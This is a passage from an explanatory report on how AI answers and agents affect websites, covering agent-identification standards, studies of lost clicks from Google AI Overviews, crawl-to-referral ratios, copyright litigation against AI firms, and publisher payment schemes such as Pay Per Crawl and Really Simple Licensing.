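Becker's paper announced a Trusted Agent Delegation coalition to work on the user's side of the problem. It starts from the principle that customers and sites should have the same relationship, and the same security duties, whether or not the customer uses an agent. A site should be able to recognise a returning customer who comes through an agent, and hold that customer responsible for what happens. The coalition intends to take its proposals to standards bodies, but Rijo notes that Cloudflare hasn't named the coalition's members.

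Meta is working on an open standard for communication between agents and businesses, mainly for online shopping. 24matins lists Meta's partners as Walmart, Stripe (a payments company), Sierra, Genesys, Rocket, NiCE and Decagon. Amazon, Delta and Yelp aren't on the list. Shopify, whose software runs many online shops, has opened its network of shops to agents without waiting for a common standard.

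None of these standards would oblige a site to admit an agent, but they could leave it with fewer security reasons to refuse, because it could verify the agent, identify the customer and limit what the agent does. If the site still refuses, its reason is more likely to be commercial, and users and regulators can judge it as such.

The standards will do less for agents that run on the user's own computer, which Becker's paper treats separately. One commenter on Slashdot predicted that agents would move into people's own browsers, where sites couldn't tell them from human users. The Ninth Circuit's ruling already gives operators a legal reason to design agents that way, and sites that refuse every agent that identifies itself give them a practical reason too. A museum that wants to know which of its visitors are programs would do better to reward agents that identify themselves, for example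 with a higher limit on requests.

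## Substitution and payment: what a site loses when a model reads its pages

Publishers who block agents are often more worried about losing readers than about their servers. Substitution happens when a user gets what a page offers without visiting it. For example, someone asks a chatbot how long to boil an egg, reads "seven minutes" and never opens the cookery site the answer came from.

Substitution, in which a model's answer replaces a visit to the site, is separate from both server load and copying protected text. An operator can fetch a page once and use its copy to answer a thousand people who might otherwise have visited, while a training crawler can take a site offline without replacing any visits that day. An answer that restates a page's facts in new words may copy nothing that copyright protects and still leave the user with no reason to visit the page.

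A site loses a visit only if the person would otherwise have visited it. Many people who ask a chatbot whether whales sleep would never have looked it up, so the number of answers drawn from a page is higher than the number of readers it lost.

### Four pages whose owners want different things

A food blogger posts a recipe for lemon cake, with ads between the photographs. Readers mostly want the ingredients and steps, and an AI model's answer can include all of them. If readers don't visit the page, the blogger loses the ad income and the chance that they will try another recipe. US copyright doesn't protect a bare list of ingredients, so the blogger may have no legal claim to the part readers wanted.

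A regional newspaper spends weeks on a report that the council plans to close a school, and hopes some readers will subscribe. A model can give the main fact, which nobody owns, in a two-sentence answer. People with children at the school will probably still want the article, but many others won't, so the paper's loss depends on how much the answer includes.

A shop publishes a product page to sell a camera. If a model's answer gives the right price and the user then orders from the shop, the shop has lost a page view it didn't need, though it may also have lost a chance to show the customer a camera bag. The shop has a stronger complaint if the answer draws on its carefully written buying guide and sends the customer to a cheaper rival.

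A city-owned water company posts a notice telling residents to boil their water until Friday. It earns nothing from visits to the page and wants everybody to know, so it hopes AI answers will substitute for visits. It would worry about residents getting an answer based on an old copy of the page and believing the water was safe.

### Click rates with and without an AI summary

The best evidence on lost visits comes from Google's AI Overviews. Google doesn't show these summaries for every search, so researchers can compare what people do with and without them.

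Agarwal and Sen (2026), in *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*, ran a randomised experiment. In January 2026 they recruited 1,065 people in the United States who used Google in Chrome on a desktop computer, and had them install a browser extension for two weeks. In one group, the extension removed each AI overview and moved the other results up. A control group saw Google as usual. About 42% of searches triggered an overview. On those searches, people averaged 0.61 clicks on ordinary results when the overview was hidden and 0.38 when it was visible, a fall of 38%. The two groups clicked about equally often on searches that triggered no overview, which is good evidence that the overviews caused the difference.

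According to PPC Land, a revision in June put the fall in clicks at 39.8% and the rise in searches without any click at 34.5%. People didn't make up for the lost clicks by searching more. Google has claimed that overviews send sites better visitors, but Agarwal and Sen found no difference in how long people stayed on the sites they opened. People who saw no overviews were just as satisfied with their searches. Agarwal and Sen report no conflict of interest. Their participants were paid volunteers who browsed often, and the experiment didn't cover phones, so the exact figure may not hold for everyone.

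In a third group, all searches went to AI Mode, Google's conversational search and the closest thing in the study to a chatbot. Participants who stayed in this group clicked on outside sites much less than the control group did. But many dropped out or bypassed the extension, so this result is much weaker evidence.

*Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues, 2026), a Pew Research Center study, found a similar gap in records of ordinary browsing by 900 US adults in March 2025. People clicked a search result on 15% of visits to pages without an overview and 8% of visits to pages with one. They clicked a source cited in the overview on about 1% of those visits.

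These figures can't show that the overviews caused the gap. Google is more likely to show overviews for long queries and questions, though the gap remained when the researchers allowed for that. The researchers also loaded the results pages on 10 and 11 April, at least ten days after people made the searches, so some people may have seen a different page. The 1% covers only the first three sources in each overview.

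The loss looks smaller when measured at one very large site, Wikipedia. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan (2026), in *Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic*, compared visits from search engines to about 500,000 English Wikipedia articles with visits to the same articles in German and, separately, in French. Google began showing AI overviews to US users by default in May 2024, but most readers of the German and French editions live in countries that didn't yet have them. From May to December, visits to the English articles fell by 5.45% relative to the German ones and 4.82% relative to the French. The researchers estimate the loss at roughly 100 million visits a month. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (2026) cites an earlier estimate of about 15%, which the October 2026 version of the Wikipedia study replaces.

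Only about 40% of English Wikipedia's traffic comes from the United States. If all the lost visits were American, they would be 12% to 14% of American visits. That is still well below 38%, but Google showed overviews for only some searches, and the Wikipedia figure averages over all searches.

Some sites may gain. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan cite a study that found Reddit communities received more comments after exposure to overviews, perhaps because overviews link to Reddit unusually often. They also note that older services such as Google News sent readers to publishers, and that Spanish publishers lost traffic when Google News was unavailable in Spain. But Google News mainly listed headlines with links, so a reader who wanted the story usually had to open it.

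Digital Content Next, the publishers' trade association, also found a loss when it surveyed its members. Over eight weeks in mid-2025, their visits from Google were down by a median of 10% from a year earlier. The association has an interest in showing harm, and a fall over a year can have several causes, so the experiment is much better evidence that summaries are one of the causes.

### Pages fetched for each visitor sent back

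Publishers also often quote the crawl-to-referral ratio in arguments about AI companies. Cloudflare calculates it by dividing an operator's requests for web pages by the visits whose Referer field names that operator's site, as PPC Land explains. A ratio of 500 means the operator fetched 500 pages for each visitor it sent. The figures below are Cloudflare's, as collected in SEOmator's *GEO Data Report, October 2026* (2026).

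| Operator | January 2026 | July 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 47,778 | 1,913 | 484 |
| OpenAI | 1,308 | 255 | 782 |
| Perplexity | 111 | 295 | 4,049 |
| Google | 3.7 | 3.8 | 3.8 |

Anthropic's ratio fell by 99% in nine months, which SEOmator attributes to Claude's answers sending more people to their sources. Anthropic told reporters in 2025 that it couldn't confirm Cloudflare's figures and that its new search feature was sending sites a fast-growing number of visitors (Dataconomy, 2025). The later numbers are consistent with that growth. Perplexity's ratio rose mainly because it crawled far more.

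The October rise in OpenAI's ratio is mostly a measurement error. ChatGPT adds a tag to the links it shows, so a site can count those visits even when the Referer field is blank. In the week of 13 September, SEOmator's site received 274 tagged visits from ChatGPT, and 149 of them also had the Referer field filled in. In the week of 18 October, it received 601, and only three had the field filled in. These figures come from a single site, run by a company that sells search-optimisation tools, but Cloudflare's count of ChatGPT referrals also fell sharply at about the same time. Visits from phone apps often lack the field too, so the published ratios are best read as upper limits.

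The ratio of pages fetched to visitors sent wouldn't measure substitution even if the counts were perfect. Suppose an operator fetches the lemon cake recipe once, answers 1,000 questions from its copy and sends the blogger 50 visitors. That ratio is far better than Google's, yet hundreds of people may have skipped a visit. If a training crawler fetches 5,000 pages that are never used in an answer, its ratio is terrible, but the site has lost no readers. The ratio is still useful to an owner in a negotiation because it compares what an operator takes with the traffic it sends back. High ratios also help Cloudflare sell its tools for blocking and charging crawlers.

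Blocking the crawlers doesn't necessarily bring readers back. Research from Rutgers and Wharton, reported by PPC Land, found that publishers who blocked language-model crawlers lost about 7% of their weekly traffic within six weeks. The researchers thought this was mainly because fewer people saw the publishers' names in AI answers. An earlier version of the study put the loss for large publishers at 23% of monthly visits, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

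### Copyright from the fetch to the answer

Taking a site's readers isn't illegal in itself, and newspapers do it to each other every day. But copyright law restricts copying, and a system that answers from a web page may copy the page several times. In the United States, an operator that copies without permission can argue fair use. Courts then consider, among other things, whether the copying serves a new purpose and whether it harms the market for the original.

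Fetching a page puts its contents in the memory of the operator's computer. In Cablevision (2008), the court held that data held in a buffer for 1.2 seconds didn't last long enough to count as a copy under copyright law. A page that an agent works on for several minutes may well count as one.

Storing the page in an index or cache makes a more durable copy, and older cases about search engines favour the operator. In 2006 a federal judge in Nevada ruled that Google's cached copies of web pages were lawful, partly because the site's owner knew how to opt out and hadn't. In 2015 an appeals court in New York allowed Google to scan whole books for a search index that showed short snippets. Both services helped people find a work, so an operator that stores articles so that people needn't read them can't rely on those cases as easily.

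Placing the text in a model's context makes another copy. The US Copyright Office, which advises Congress, discussed retrieval-augmented generation in a pre-publication report on generative AI released in May 2025. It thought the use was less likely to serve a new purpose if the system summarises or abridges the articles it retrieves than if it supplies links. Courts don't have to follow the Office's view, but publishers can cite it.

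Substitution matters most in the model's output, because that is what the user reads. In 2013 a federal judge in New York ruled against Meltwater, a company that scraped news sites and sent excerpts to paying subscribers, and counted as evidence how rarely those subscribers clicked through to the articles.

Publishers have since brought similar claims against AI companies. Fourteen of them, including Condé Nast and The Atlantic, sued the Canadian developer Cohere in February 2025. Cohere asked the court to dismiss the part of the case about summaries, arguing that the summaries contained only facts. Judge Colleen McMahon refused in November 2025 because the publishers had plausibly alleged that some summaries also copied the articles' expression. In April 2025 another judge of the same court had dismissed a claim over bullet-point summaries of articles from the Center for Investigative Reporting,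 finding them too different from the originals. The two decisions are compatible if infringement depends mainly on how long a summary is and how closely it follows the original.

The New York Post and Dow Jones, which publishes The Wall Street Journal, sued Perplexity in October 2024. They accuse it of copying their articles into an index and giving users answers that replace the articles. In August 2025 Judge Katherine Polk Failla refused to dismiss the case or move it to California. Her ruling was about where Perplexity could be sued, not whether retrieval infringes copyright. McMahon's ruling also left fair use undecided.

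### Like Company v Google

The European Union's highest court is considering the same problem. Like Company, which runs free, ad-supported Hungarian websites, says Google's Gemini chatbot infringed its rights in 2023 and 2024. The company relies on a right that EU law gives press publishers over the online use of their publications, rather than on copyright in its articles, so a win would do little for a food blogger.

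Maciej Szpunar, an Advocate General who advises the court's judges, gave an opinion on 3 November 2026. A press release, the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia* (2026), sets out two factors that decide whether a chatbot's use of an article falls under the publisher's right:

- whether the chatbot obtained the article unlawfully, in particular by getting round an effective technical barrier such as a paywall
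- whether the answer only reports facts, or reuses the article's way of expressing them so recognisably that the user no longer needs the original

In *Google's Gemini can infringe press rights in 2 ways*, Rijo (2026) interprets either factor as enough for infringement. Szpunar would hold the chatbot's provider responsible if such uses are part of its business model, or if it hasn't taken credible and effective measures against them. In *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar*, Szpunar (2026) also treats the temporary copies made during retrieval as free only in some circumstances.

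Google had argued that a publisher who leaves articles open implicitly agrees to let a chatbot use them. Szpunar rejected this argument, though the Nevada judge had accepted a similar one about Google's cache. The difference seems reasonable, because Google showed the cached copy beside a link in its search results, and a site that wanted readers had some reason to accept that.

Like Company's own example probably fails the test. The company had published an article about Kozsó, a singer who wanted to bring freshwater dolphins to an aquarium at Lake Balaton, and a user asked Gemini to summarise it. Gemini described a pool 25 metres long, 15 wide and 5 deep, holding 1,000 cubic metres of water, and reported that critics feared for the dolphins. None of this was in the article, and a full pool of that size would hold 1,875 cubic metres, not 1,000. The answer misinformed the reader, and the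 site may have lost a visit because of it, but Gemini could hardly have copied the article's wording for details the article didn't include.

Under the test, substitution counts toward infringement only when the answer also takes the article's expression. A chatbot could report every fact in the story about the school, and lose the newspaper its reader, without infringing copyright. The rule that nobody owns facts is worth keeping, because otherwise the first paper to report a closure would own the news of it. But the rule also means that copyright can't fully protect the income that pays for reporting.

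The opinion doesn't bind the court, and Digital Policy Alert lists the case as still under deliberation. The European Copyright Society, a group of legal scholars, had urged the judges to be cautious because the facts are "murky". The law professor Thibault Schrepel objects in *The first AI opinion and the bargaining position it assumes* (2026) that Szpunar's reasoning depends on publishers being able to bargain with Google, which no competition authority has found to be true.

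### How the payment schemes work

**Licensing deals** usually pay a publisher a fixed sum for a feed of its articles, and sometimes pay more for heavier use. Press reports valued News Corp's 2024 deal with OpenAI at more than $250 million over five years, and The New York Times' 2025 deal with Amazon at $20 million to $25 million a year. News Corp is also suing another AI company through its subsidiary Dow Jones. Cloudflare counted more than 50 major agreements in the year to July 2026, according to IT Brief New Zealand. AI companies have little reason to negotiate contracts with small sites such as a recipe blog.

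**Yelp's paid programme** works through an official interface. The agent's operator agrees to Yelp's terms and receives a key, a string of characters that identifies its account. When a user asks for a plumber, the agent sends the key with its query and gets back structured listings without opening Yelp's pages. Yelp can charge for these queries, and the money goes to Yelp rather than to the customers who wrote the reviews. It can also cut off a key if the operator breaks the terms.

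**Pay Per Crawl**, which Cloudflare launched as a private test in July 2025, was meant to work without a negotiation for each site:

1. The site owner decides which crawlers may enter free, which must pay and which must stay out, and sets a price per request.
2. A registered crawler asks for a page and signs the request.
3. Cloudflare sends back the status code 402, which means "Payment Required", with the price.
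4. If the operator accepts, its crawler repeats the request with a line agreeing to pay. A crawler can skip the extra exchange by stating the most it will pay in its first request.
5. Cloudflare delivers the page, records the charge, collects the money from the operator and passes it to the owner.

PPC Land notes that the code had been "largely dormant" since the early web. The scheme's weakness is that it charges for fetching, so an operator could pay once for the lemon cake recipe and use its copy in a thousand answers.

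In July 2026 Cloudflare announced that it was replacing the scheme with Pay Per Use, which pays a publisher when its content shapes an AI answer. The Next Web (2026) named the first partners as Ceramic.ai and You.com, both far smaller than OpenAI or Google. Paying for use reflects the publisher's loss more closely, but somebody has to decide which pages shaped the answer. Citations aren't enough to decide this, because a model can rely on a page it doesn't cite. The AI operator has the best records, but it also pays the publishers, so they would need some way to audit it. At the same time, Cloudflare opened a waiting list for a tool that charges agents per request, according to *Cloudflare’s Web Crawler Flare-Up*.

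**Really Simple Licensing (RSL)**, launched in September 2025 with support from Reddit, Yahoo and Medium, lets a site publish its terms in a machine-readable licence file. The site's owner adds the file's address to robots.txt. The file lists the uses the owner allows and shows whether they are free or require attribution, a subscription, or a fee for each crawl or answer. An operator that wants the content is supposed to read the file and obtain a licence. Sites of any size can use the format and can join a collective that negotiates for its members, as songwriters' societies do. But like robots.txt, the file doesn't stop an operator that ignores it.

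### What a small site might earn

Prices for access to pages are likely to be low. Parallel sells web searches for a tenth of a cent each, so it can't pay much more than that for a page.

Suppose AI assistants fetch the food blogger's pages 200 times a day and the blogger earns a tenth of a cent each time, or $73 a year. If one fetch in four replaces a visit that would have brought in two cents from ads, the blogger loses $365 a year in ad revenue. The price would have to be half a cent per fetch to cover that loss. A big publisher whose pages attract 20 million fetches a day would receive $7.3 million a year at the original price, and could probably negotiate a higher one.

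Money from clicks would be hard to replace in full. Agarwal and Sen point out that visitors also subscribe, come back and show a publisher what its audience likes, and a payment per citation covers none of this. They also doubt that opting out would help much. The UK's competition authority has proposed letting publishers keep their pages out of AI Overviews, but an overview can still appear, built from other sites, and take clicks from the results below. A publisher that opts out alone may lose its mention in the overview and recover few of its readers. Agarwal and Sen suggest making the links to sources more prominent, which would help small sites without requiring them to negotiate.

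### Large sites, rich operators and unwritten pages

Payment could favor companies that are already large. Agarwal and Sen expect large publishers to get licensing deals while small ones lack the bargaining power, which could concentrate money and visibility in AI answers among the large publishers. *Cloudflare’s Web Crawler Flare-Up* describes a similar advantage for large AI companies, which have already collected much of the web, while newer ones would have to pay for it.

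At a tenth of a cent a page, the chatbot in the earlier example about load, which has a million users and opens 30 million pages a day, would owe about $11 million a year, or $11 per user. A paid service could cover that more easily than a free one. If sites charge per fetch, a larger rival also pays less per answer, because more of its users can share each copy. A student who checks 200 prices would owe only 20 cents, but might have to register a crawler and set up a payment account first. A free allowance for small users would solve most of that problem if large operators couldn't split themselves into many small ones.

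Supporters of payment reply that somebody has to pay for pages to be written. Cloudflare argued in 2025 that original content is "the fuel that powers AI engines" and that its creators should be compensated directly. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan describe how fewer visits could bring publishers less money, leading them to write less and leaving AI systems with less to draw on. Operators would eventually suffer too, but no single operator can prevent this by paying on its own, since its rivals would benefit from the same pages.

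There is less evidence that people will stop writing for websites than that clicks have fallen. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan cite studies showing that people asked fewer questions on Stack Overflow, a site where programmers help each other, after ChatGPT appeared. The people who write there are volunteers, so paying the site's owner wouldn't necessarily bring them back. Wikipedia also depends on volunteers, and people who never visit it can't become editors. A city's water company, by contrast, will keep publishing notices regardless of how chatbots use them.

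The argument for payment is therefore strongest for regional newspapers, which have to pay a reporter for weeks of work before anyone can summarise it in two sentences. They are also the sites most likely to be left out of individual deals. A collective licence with a published price would suit them better than private contracts, and would let a new AI company buy on the same terms as Google.
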